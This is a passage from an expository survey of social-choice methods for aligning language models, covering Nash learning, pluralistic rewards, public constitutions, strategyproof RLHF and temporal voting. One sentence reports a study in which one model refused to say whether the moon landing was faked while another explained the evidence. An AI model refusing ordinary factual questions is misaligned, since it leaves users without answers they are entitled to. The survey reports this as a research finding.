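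### Training by self-play

A computer can find a maximal lottery over a short list of answers by solving a linear program. A language model has far too many possible answers for that. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed instead training the model to play the game whose equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

The first step is to replace the reward model with a preference model $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, a network that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the chance that a random person prefers the first. It can represent a cycle because it compares answers in pairs. With enough data, its prediction for a pair also doesn't depend on which other answers the developers included, unlike a Borda score.

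The language model then plays against a version of itself. For each prompt, it writes one answer and the opponent writes another. The preference model's prediction minus one half serves as the reward, together with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The choice of opponent matters. A model that mostly answers A learns to answer C, which beats A; it then learns to answer B, then A again, and may never settle. In the method called Nash-MD, the opponent is therefore a blend of the current policy $\pi_t$ and the starting policy,

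$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha_t\tau}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha_t\tau}$$

and the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\alpha_t\,P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the step size, $\tau$ is the weight of the drift penalty, and $P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)$ is the chance that a random person prefers $y$ to an answer from the opponent. Answers that beat the opponent more often gain probability.

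Munos and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the policy approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, and that the Kullback–Leibler distance between the two is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ after $T$ rounds. The proof applies only to policies whose probability for each answer can be set separately, which isn't true of neural networks.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that this equilibrium is the maximal lottery when there is no penalty and indifferent annotators choose at random. A penalty can move the equilibrium far from the lottery. In the three-answer example, if the starting model gives each answer equal probability, a penalty weight of 0.1 leads to about 26% A, 42% B and 33% C. A weight of 0.01 leads to 30% A, 52% B and 18% C, which is close to the lottery, but the bound on the number of rounds is a hundred times larger.

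The *Jackpot!* experiments used Gemma 2 2b, a small language model from Google, and simulated annotators who compared colours. When the annotators' preferences formed a three-way cycle, the model trained by self-play named each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained by RLHF always named the same arbitrary colour. In a second test, three of five simulated people ranked blue first and red second, and the other two ranked red first and blue last. The RLHF model named red, the Borda winner. The self-play model named blue almost every time, with or without a third colour. These tests show that self-play can reach the lottery when there are three one-word answers.

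Munos and colleagues also tested their method on a more realistic task, summarising texts, with a larger language model as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons. Plain self-play won 48.9%, and a model trained only against the starting model won 14.8%. They caution that these results don't show that either approach is better, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality. Because the test used a single judge, it also doesn't measure how well the method handles disagreement between people.

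### What the lottery guarantees, and to whom

The proof by Gölz and colleagues that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion is short. Suppose a person values the lottery's answer at $u$ and the best policy's answer at $v$, both between 0 and 1, and chooses with consistency $\eta$. The person's chance of preferring the lottery's answer, minus the chance of preferring the other, satisfies

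$$2\sigma\big(\eta(u-v)\big) - 1 \;\le\; 2\eta\left(\tfrac{1}{4}u - \ell v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12}{\eta}$$

Here 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, where it is steepest, and $\ell$ is its average slope up to the largest possible difference in utility. When we average both sides over everyone, the left side becomes the lottery's margin against the best policy. A maximal lottery never has a negative margin, so the right side can't be negative either, and the best policy's welfare is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the lottery's. The factor $1/(4\ell)$ equals the lower bound for any rule that uses one comparison per annotator.

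The proof still works when both players must stay within a drift limit, so the lottery at least ties with the best policy inside that limit.

The guarantee concerns the average over the whole population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how much worse a particular group can do. They used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. For each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age or coffee expertise, they divided the welfare of the best single lottery by the welfare the group received. The ratio for the worst-off group averaged 1.28 under Nash learning, against 1.12 when every coffee was equally likely. Learning one lottery for everybody raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups.

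Their own method keeps a lottery for each group. A person gets a weighted mixture of the lotteries for all the groups they belong to, and each comparison they make shifts those lotteries towards the answer they chose. The method cut the worst group's ratio to 1.08. In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and the ratio fell from 1.36 to 1.07. The method needs to know which groups a user belongs to, and somebody has to decide which groups count. For the coffee study, Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups by judgment after looking at part of the data.

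A lottery can also give a minority nothing. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, the maximal lottery always selects the first. Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning still preserves minority preferences, because a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly with the square root of the number of answers. But this result uses the same Luce model, where the answer with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner in the wider population. A developer who surveyed more people would find that winner, and the lottery would then give the minority nothing.

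The lottery can change abruptly near such a boundary. If A's margin over B in the three-answer example shrank to almost nothing, the lottery would give A about 40% and B 60%. One more vote for B could then make B the Condorcet winner and reduce A's share to zero.

Users may also dislike getting an answer chosen by chance. Language models usually sample their words at random already, but most of the resulting variation is in wording. With a lottery over conflicting advice, a model could advise one person to sue and another to settle purely by chance. Taking turns over repeated decisions can sometimes replace the lottery, and a system can also show several answers side by side. The experiments above measured win rates and ratings, not how people felt about random answers.

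### Matching the population's shares

Population-proportional alignment aims to give each view a share of the model's behaviour that matches the share of people who hold it. The simplest version draws a person at random and gives the answer that person likes best. In the three-answer example, the model would answer A 35% of the time, B 25% and C 40%. In the case of 51% against 49%, it would give the minority's preferred answer 49% of the time.

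Pooled comparisons limit these shares but don't determine them. Since 35% of people prefer A to C, at most 35% can have A as their favourite. The same reasoning gives at most 45% for B and 40% for C. Because these limits add up to 120% rather than 100%, a range of shares is possible.

Proportionality also has drawbacks. A compromise that everyone ranks second would never appear, because it is nobody's favourite. And if 1% of people want a dangerous answer, a strictly proportional model gives it 1% of the time.

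Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, require proportionality between pairs of answers instead, which comparisons can test. They replace the reward model with a set of reward models $r_1, \dots, r_k$ that have weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ adding up to 1. The share of the set that prefers $y$ to $z$ is

$$\hat p(y,z) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y) > r_j(z)\big]$$

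where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The set is pairwise calibrated if this matches the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, for every pair. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two.

A set of reward models can represent a cycle even though each model ranks the answers consistently. Four models with the same rankings and weights as the 100 annotators would match the shares in all three contests exactly. Three models that rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, with weights of about 28%, 38% and 33%, would miss each share by about seven percentage points.

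Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed to achieve an error of $\varepsilon$ is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, however large the population. The idea is the same as in opinion polling. If developers could copy the reward functions of 25 randomly chosen people, the expected squared error would be at most 0.01, or a typical miss of at most ten percentage points. But developers can't observe those functions, and finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt when every preference share is known.

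In practice, the procedure builds the set one model at a time. It trains each new reward model on the gap between the observed shares and the current set's shares, then adds it to the set with a suitable weight. In tests, the resulting sets had lower calibration error than the best possible single reward, and their members differed from one another. A single reward is a weak baseline, however, because a single ranking implies a share of 0% or 100% for each pair and so misses a 60–40 split by at least 40 points.

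The members of a calibrated set need not correspond to real groups, because different populations can have the same pairwise shares. For example, an even mix of the rankings ABC and CBA would be perfectly calibrated to a population split evenly among all six rankings.

A calibrated set could also include a model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues define an outlier as a reward model that disagrees with people much more often than the best possible single model, and prove that developers can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration. The guarantee is loose, though. If the typical calibration error starts at one percentage point, removing every model whose disagreement rate exceeds five times the lowest possible rate plus six points could raise the error to 26 points.

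Developers would then train one language model on each reward model and decide how to use the resulting language models. They could show users the full range of answers, merge those answers into a consensus statement, or give each user the model that fits them best. They could also pick a model at random for each request, with probability proportional to its weight, but the earlier objection to chance would apply here too.

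### A jury that votes on each answer

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses individual people's reward models as voters. The method learns a small number of basic reward functions from a large dataset that records who made each comparison. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of these functions, so adding someone new requires estimating only a few weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough. When a user asks a question, the language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and an explicit voting rule picks the one the user sees. As values change, developers survey new people and add their reward models to the jury pool, without retraining the language model or the basic functions.

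Freedman tried this with simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose values were weights on six moral concerns such as care, authority and purity. The reward models, estimated from each annotator's comparisons, ranked 86% to 91% of pairs of new answers correctly. Juries of 30 then chose among answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four rules. These were Borda's rule, Copeland's rule, plurality (which counts first places) and instant runoff (which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places and transfers its votes).

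The four rules agreed in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but on only one of three questions when the jury mixed the three centuries. On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite, while Borda's and Copeland's rules most often chose the 20th-century jury's. The 16th-century jurors had much more uniform rankings than the others, which probably helped them under rules that depend on first places. The results also depended on which jurors were drawn. In 200 random draws of the mixed jury, the most frequent winner on marriage under instant runoff won only 41% of the time.

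Freedman set the weights for each century by hand, so the experiment couldn't show how real values have changed. It does show that even with an explicit vote, someone still has to make hard choices about the rule, the jurors and how to generate candidates. The jury also can't elect an answer that the language model didn't propose.

Freedman also bounds the error from out-of-date jurors. If the population's values move by at most $\delta$ between surveys and the jury includes equal numbers of people from the last $\omega$ surveys, this error is at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$, or $2\delta$ with five surveys. Keeping more surveys reduces sampling error by enlarging the jury, but makes the jury more out of date. The bound measures values only in terms of the original basic functions. If people come to care about something that those functions don't capture, new weights can't represent it.

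### When each person gets their own model

A system could also use personal reward models separately, giving each user the answers that their own model ranks highest. This avoids the vote on matters that affect only that user. But Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and they mention proposals to limit it.

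The work on calibrated rewards favours small sets partly because of concern about echo chambers. A user who chooses among five models is less likely to end up with one that shares all their opinions than a user whose model learns from everything they say. But people can still choose the model that agrees with them most and never see the others. Showing them all five answers would expose them to more views, though it would take five times as much computation and give them more to read.

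## Who is asked, and whether they answer truthfully

Every rule described so far starts from a list of voters and their preferences. Developers have to decide who is on that list, and those people may have reasons to misstate their preferences.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) divides the problem into three choices: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers can't settle these choices by asking society, because they would first have to decide whom to ask, how to ask them and how to count the answers.

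A designer can rig who has standing by counting only likely allies, as governments do when they make it harder for some citizens to vote. Outsiders can also change who counts. In Baum's most extreme case, one country builds a powerful AI system that follows the values of everyone alive, and a rival country takes control of it by killing the first country's population. If AI systems themselves had standing, someone could run many copies of one that shared their views.

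Loaded questions and a restricted list of options distort the measurement of preferences. In RLHF, the developers usually write the annotators' instructions and choose which two answers they compare, so they have many opportunities to distort the results, deliberately or not. Outsiders can also distort them by spreading propaganda or feeding the system inputs designed to mislead it.

Baum's example for aggregation is gerrymandering, drawing electoral districts so that some people's votes have more effect. Choosing which answers to compare can have a similar effect in training, since near-copies of one answer can change the winner. Several methods are usually defensible, so a designer can try each and keep the one that gives the result they want.

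Baum counts any action that shifts the collective choice in the actor's favour as manipulation, and some of these actions are good. Campaigners for women's suffrage, for example, changed who had standing. Telling good manipulation from bad requires an ethical standard that doesn't come from the vote.

### Annotators as a sample of convenience

Developers generally hire whichever annotators a supplier can provide, so the annotators are a convenience sample. Conitzer and colleagues list crowdwork platforms and companies such as Scale AI and Lionbridge among the suppliers.

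Suppose 60% of people under 35 prefer answer A to answer B, but only 35% of older people do. If 80% of the annotators are under 35, A wins 55% of the comparisons. But if 40% of the model's users are under 35, only 45% of users prefer A. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would only make developers more confident in the wrong winner. They could correct for age if they had recorded it, but they couldn't recover the views of people they never hired.

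*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records who gives feedback on language models. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a model, then talked to models about topics they chose and rated the answers on a sliding scale.

Kirk and colleagues sorted most of the opening prompts into 22 topics and found that traits such as gender, age, religion and region of birth sometimes predicted which topics people raised, although people of varied backgrounds contributed to every topic. When annotators write their own prompts, each group therefore has the most influence on the topics it raises most often. Inviting people to discuss their values or something controversial also changed what they asked about.

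Participants also disagreed about what they wanted from a model. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 on average. Value alignment averaged 54, and answers varied so widely that more than four in ten people probably rated it below the midpoint.

Even this sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and it included only English speakers. Kirk and colleagues matched their British and American samples to census data on age, ethnicity and gender, but still found some skew.

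What people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that differences between conversations, models and tasks may explain this. Developers who ask people for general principles may therefore get a different result from those who ask them to compare answers.

### Asking the public for principles

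In Constitutional AI, a language model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". This replaces many human comparisons, but someone still has to write the principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, considers this method more transparent than RLHF because the public can read and debate a list of principles more easily than a mass of crowdworkers' choices.

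Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave that task to the public in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a joint project of the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and geography. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 statements remained after moderation.

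Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. Huang and colleagues then gave each statement $s$ a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the share of each group $g$ that agrees with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group support a statement, it scores 0.69. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74, even though slightly fewer people support it overall. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

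Although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls this process a kind of rule by the majority, a statement needed at least about 72% support in both groups to pass. This threshold protects only the groups that the software detects. A minority too small or scattered to form its own group couldn't block a statement, but a coordinated bloc that voted alike might be able to.

The researchers kept a good deal of discretion. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, merged duplicates and reworded the results as instructions to a model. They removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because the model could not do so. They set the cut-off to give 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution.

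They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Participants mostly agreed. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by about 75 percentage points. But people agree more easily on general statements. Most want a model to be both respectful and honest, and may disagree only when an answer has to sacrifice one for the other.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using a public constitution and the other Anthropic's. The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

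The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who compared them found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public model declined to give an opinion more often on political survey questions, and its answers matched the views of every American political group less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points.

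These differences are consistent with the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

### Who makes the final decision

OpenAI has since asked people to judge examples, then derived rules from their judgments. Its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later study of about the same size. Participants living in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the answers.

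The company then had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training and would have appeared under a different Spec. The average also doesn't show whether disagreement is spread evenly across people or concentrated in a fifth of them who reject all of the model's judgments.

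OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest, either on principle or because they weren't feasible. The reviewers also considered safety policy, planned product changes and risks the study didn't cover, such as targeted political persuasion on a large scale. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants.

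The public's role has therefore been advisory. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback on a document that the company maintains. Anthropic employees have helped write the constitution for its Claude models, and one of them, Carlsmith (2026), discussed the work at Yale Law School in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*. American lawmakers can't easily take over the task. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) warns that regulating the contents of such documents conflicts with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

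### Annotators who exaggerate

Suppose three people each say how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developers use the average. One wants 3, another wants 5, and the third, Ann, wants 6. If they all answer honestly, the average is 4.67. If Ann says 10 instead, the average is 6, which is what she wants.

Annotators who compare answers can also exaggerate, by choosing as someone with different values would. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and a method that estimates each one's reward and maximises the total. We can think of the first as caring only about practical detail and the second only about warnings. Answer *a* has 0.5 units of each, while answer *b* has 0.75 units of detail and no warnings.

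| | Value of *a* | Value of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| First annotator, exaggerating | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second annotator | 0.5 | 0 |

With honest labels, *a* wins 1 to 0.75. The first annotator then chooses as if they disliked warnings as much as they like detail. Their labels now make *a* seem worthless to them, so *b* wins 0.75 to 0.5. The first annotator gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

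Similar misreporting works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the lowest reward, because an annotator can pretend to be the one who would be worst off.

A single annotator can do much more damage than this. In a case based on Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof, ten annotators care about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each, and an eleventh cares only about humour, with a weight of 1. One answer has 0.99 units of accuracy. The other has 0.01 units of humour and 1 unit of emoji, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh annotator pretends to care only about emoji, with a weight of 1, the second answer wins by 1 to 0.99, even though its true total value is 0.01.

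Ordinary RLHF pools the labels without estimating each person's reward, but Borda's rule creates its own incentive to misreport. Alice acted on that incentive in the first section when she ranked a strong rival last.

These examples show that the incentive exists, but not how often people act on it. A paid worker who supplies a few labels out of a million can hardly affect the model and may never use it. An organised group taking part in a public consultation has more influence and probably more interest in the result.

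### What strategyproof training gives up

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to training as well as to elections. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with a single prompt, giving each answer its own feature so that annotators' rewards can produce any ranking of the answers. A training method that always picks exactly one answer is then a voting rule. If it is strategyproof and at least three answers can win, it must be a dictatorship.

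A dictatorship can waste nearly all the available welfare. Suppose one of 100 annotators decides everything, and their favourite answer is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. Their second choice is worth almost 1 to all 100. The method picks the favourite, which gives a total welfare of about 1, when the second choice would have given nearly 100. In general, with $k$ annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare.

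Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this bound to randomised methods. Picking a random annotator and following their choice gives everyone equal power and no reason to lie, but it never selects a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

Better rules are possible if we assume limits on what people can want. In the caution example, developers could use the median, the middle of the three answers. The median is 5 whether Ann says 6 or 10, and she can change it only by saying less than 5, which would move it further from what she wants.

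Wojtowicz and colleagues use a general principle that explains the difference. Other people's reports determine a menu of possible outcomes for each person, and under a strategyproof rule, each person gets their favourite outcome on that menu by reporting honestly. Under the median, Ann's menu runs from 3 to 5, and she gets 5 if she reports honestly. Under the average, it runs from 2.67 to 6, but she gets only 4.67 if she reports honestly.

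Kleine Buening and colleagues built a training method that estimates each annotator's weights separately, takes the median weight on each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. They prove that the method is approximately strategyproof if rewards are linear in known features and the model can adjust each feature independently. Developers must also know who supplied each label. The limit on what an annotator can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons they make, so halving that limit takes four times as many comparisons.

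The method discards information about strength of preference. Under these assumptions, the best policy raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if negative. With exact estimates, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Suppose two-thirds of annotators give warnings a weight of −0.1 and the rest give them a weight of 5. The average weight is 1.6, but the median is −0.1, so the model gives as few warnings as it can.

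Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the welfare loss disappears with enough annotators and enough comparisons from each. Their result holds only if the median approaches the average as the number of annotators grows. In a lopsided population like this one, the median doesn't approach the average, however many people the developers ask.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules under which people vote separately on each pair of answers, and an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely to be chosen. They prove that when utilities are linear in known features, these rules are strategyproof, meaning that no one gains by misreporting their preferences. The rules count only which answer a person prefers, not how strongly, so exaggerating has no effect. One such rule follows a randomly chosen annotator on each question.

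RLHF becomes strategyproof in this setting if annotators always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match those the model later faces. Real annotators are less consistent, so someone who would honestly pick a mild favourite 60% of the time can gain influence by picking it every time. The result also assumes that the model chooses between two answers with the fitted probabilities. If developers instead train it to find the highest-scoring of many answers, annotators again face the incentives of Borda's rule.

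Picking a random annotator again loses information about strength of preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the method's worst-case welfare loss has no limit, although the loss was modest in all four of their datasets.

**Payments.** Developers could instead charge each annotator for the loss their labels cause others. In the example with detail and warnings, the first annotator would gain 0.25 by misreporting but be charged 0.5, so they would be better off reporting honestly. This requires measuring everyone's utility in money, which can give richer people more influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment schemes are often impractical.

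Methods that keep updating each worker's weight mostly assume that workers report honestly, according to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026). *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

All these methods address false reports of fixed preferences. They don't protect people from a system that changes what they want, because those people can report their new preferences truthfully.

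## Combining fixed preferences over a sequence of decisions

The rules described so far apply to one decision at a time. Suppose ten friends go out to dinner ten times, and each time the same six want pizza and the other four want curry. Under majority rule they have pizza ten times. Every vote counted equally, and nobody lied or changed their mind, but four people never got what they wanted.

The winning side doesn't even have to be a majority. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) describes a group in which a third always want pizza, while the others all hate it but can't agree on an alternative. If the restaurant with the most votes wins, everyone eats pizza every week.

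The ten friends could draw one person at random each week to choose. The curry lovers would then get four dinners on average, but with bad luck they might get one or none. The friends can guarantee them four by keeping track of past dinners.

### Taking turns

One way to do this is to maximise Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, over the whole sequence. If the friends have pizza $k$ times and each person's utility is the number of dinners they liked, the product is $k^6(10-k)^4$. It is highest when $k$ is 6, which leaves four dinners for curry.

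The product has to use each person's total utility across rounds. In *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer give an example with two people and three options. The first option gives one person a utility of 3 and the other 0, the second does the reverse, and the third gives each person 1. In any single round, the third option has the highest product. But if the same options come up every round, alternating between the first two gives each person an average of 1.5 per round instead of 1.

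A planner usually doesn't know which options will come up later, so Freeman and colleagues study two rules that use only the past and present. Greedy picks the option that maximizes the product of people's total utilities so far. Proportional Fair, which comes from computer networking, divides each person's utility for an option by the utility that person has already received, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest sum.

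Suppose the first person has received 1 so far and the second has received 3. One option would give them 2 and 3, and another would give them 3 and 1. Greedy picks the first option, because 3 × 6 is more than 4 × 4. Proportional Fair picks the second, because 3/1 + 1/3 is more than 2/1 + 3/3. Both rules favour people who have received little, but Proportional Fair does so more strongly here.

These rules require numerical utilities. Perpetual voting, which Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, only requires people to say which options they approve of in each round. A basic test for perpetual voting rules is simple proportionality, which *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes. If preferences never change and everyone approves of just one option, each option must win a share of rounds proportional to its number of supporters. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly,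 2021) observes that this special case is equivalent to apportionment, the task of dividing seats in a parliament among parties.

One rule of this kind, Perpetual Phragmén, treats each decision as a load of 1 shared among the people who approve of the winning option. It picks the option that leaves those people with the lowest average load. A pizza dinner adds 1/6 to each pizza lover's load, and a curry dinner adds 1/4 to each curry lover's load. Pizza wins the first week, since 1/6 is less than 1/4. Curry wins the second, because another pizza dinner would raise the pizza lovers' loads to 1/3. After ten dinners everyone has a load of 1, and the friends have had six pizza dinners and four curry dinners.

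Perpetual Phragmén also guarantees representation to groups whose members agree in only some rounds. It satisfies proportional justified representation, which requires that if all members of a group $S$ of the $n$ voters approve a common option in $t$ of the rounds, at least $\lfloor t\,|S|/n \rfloor$ of the winning options each have a supporter in the group. This guarantees the curry lovers four dinners that at least one of them approves, while a weaker requirement, justified representation, guarantees them only one.

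Proportionality reduces the total number of approvals. Ten pizza dinners that each please six people total 60 approvals, while six pizza dinners and four curry dinners, which each please four people, total 52. The loss is 13%, and it would still be 13% over a hundred dinners. If the curry lovers were entitled to only one dinner, the loss would be 2 approvals out of 60, or 2 out of 600 over a hundred dinners. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) proves more generally that the worst-case loss from justified representation vanishes as the number of rounds grows, but the loss from stronger requirements can persist. Counting approvals may exaggerate the loss, though, because it assumes that a tenth pizza dinner is worth as much to a pizza lover as a first curry dinner is to a curry lover.

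Tracking past outcomes also gives people a new reason to lie. In an example from Borodin and Lueger, three friends all approve of restaurant *a* in the first week, and each wants a different restaurant in the second. If they are honest under Perpetual Phragmén, each has a load of 1/3 after the first week, and a tie-break settles the second. Suppose the third friend instead claims to want *b* in the first week. Restaurant *a* still wins, but the other two friends each have a load of 1/2 and the third has a load of 0. The third friend therefore gets their choice in the second week as well.

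Borodin and Lueger prove that under this rule, lying never helps a person in the round in which they lie. This offers some protection when people care mainly about the current decision or can't predict later ones. Borodin and Lueger know of no rule that is both fully strategyproof and strictly proportional. Serial Dictator, in which people take turns deciding alone, comes close because it is strategyproof and its shortfall from proportional justified representation stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. But like picking a random annotator, it can miss a compromise that everyone would accept.

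### Scoring a whole history

Borodin and Lueger suggest using these rules in virtual democracy, since its learned models vote on a long series of decisions. An AI system that plans ahead needs a more general method that can score an entire course of events. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, propose one with three parts: a measure of how well each person has done so far, a rule for selecting when to check, and a way to combine the measurements into one score.

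The score depends on when the tallies are checked. Suppose the friends have six pizza dinners in a row and then four curry dinners. If the only check comes at the end, this schedule scores the same as alternating. But suppose there is also a check after five dinners, and the score is the product of everyone's tallies at both checks. The schedule now scores zero, because the curry lovers have had no curry by the first check. A schedule with three pizza dinners and two curry dinners in the first half scores well. Checking after every dinner would give every schedule a score of zero, because somebody always has a tally of zero after the first dinner.

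Klassen and colleagues note that scoring whole histories also allows for preferences about order, such as wanting dessert after the main course. A system that aims for a high score generally has to remember something about the past. Their position paper has no experiments and leaves open which scoring scheme is best.

### Different degrees of patience

People may want the same things but disagree about how long to wait for them. Economists describe patience with a discount factor. If someone's yearly discount factor is 0.5, a benefit next year counts half as much as the same benefit now, and a benefit in two years counts a quarter as much. Suppose two people have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and the group averages their valuations.

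| Option | Value to the impatient person | Value to the patient person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 in one year | 7 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| 10 in one year | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 14 in two years | 3.5 | 11.34 | 7.42 |

The impatient person always prefers the 10 and the patient person always prefers the 14. But the group prefers 10 now to 14 next year, and 14 in two years to 10 in one. If it decides to wait for the 14 and averages again a year later, it will abandon that plan and take the 10. This happens because delay shrinks the impatient person's valuations faster, which gives the patient person more influence over choices about the distant future.

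Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that the problem extends beyond averaging. They call a collective utility function time-consistent if its ranking of two streams of benefits doesn't depend on when the streams start or on any periods in which they are the same. If everyone has a different discount factor, every smooth collective utility function that is time-consistent and respects unanimity is dictatorial, meaning that it follows one person's preferences and ignores everyone else's.

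A compromise discount factor of 0.7 would be time-consistent, but it violates unanimity. Consider a change that brings 12 more now, 35 less next year and 25 more the year after. Its value at a discount factor of $\delta$ is $12 - 35\delta + 25\delta^2$. This is 0.75 at both people's discount factors, 0.5 and 0.9, so both want the change. At 0.7 it is −0.25, so the group would reject it.

Majority voting doesn't help either. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three people whose discount factors are 0, 0.5 and 1. They vote on whether to keep a steady income, change it by +1, −6 and +6 over three periods, or change it by +2, −6 and +3. The result is a Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers the first change to the steady income, a majority prefers the second change to the first, and a majority prefers the steady income to the second change.

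In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) object that this definition of time consistency demands too much. In their view, a group is consistent if a plan that is best today is still best when tomorrow comes. A group can achieve this without a dictator if it lets the weight $w_i$ on each person's utility change over time:

$$w_i(t) \;\propto\; w_i(0)\,\delta_i^{\,t}$$

where $\delta_i$ is person $i$'s discount factor and $t$ is the number of years since the group made its plan. In the example, the weights start out equal and are about 36% and 64% after one year. The group then values 14 a year later at 10.6, which is more than 10, so it keeps to its plan. But the impatient person's weight keeps falling, to 5% after five years and 0.3% after ten.

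Whether this is fair depends on the case. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who still gave the twins equal weight would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, because Ada has already had her share. But when successive generations decide how fast to use up an oil field, each makes its own decision and is unlikely to accept weights that its ancestors chose, so Millner and Heal expect such reversals to be more common between generations.

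### A reward that depends on history

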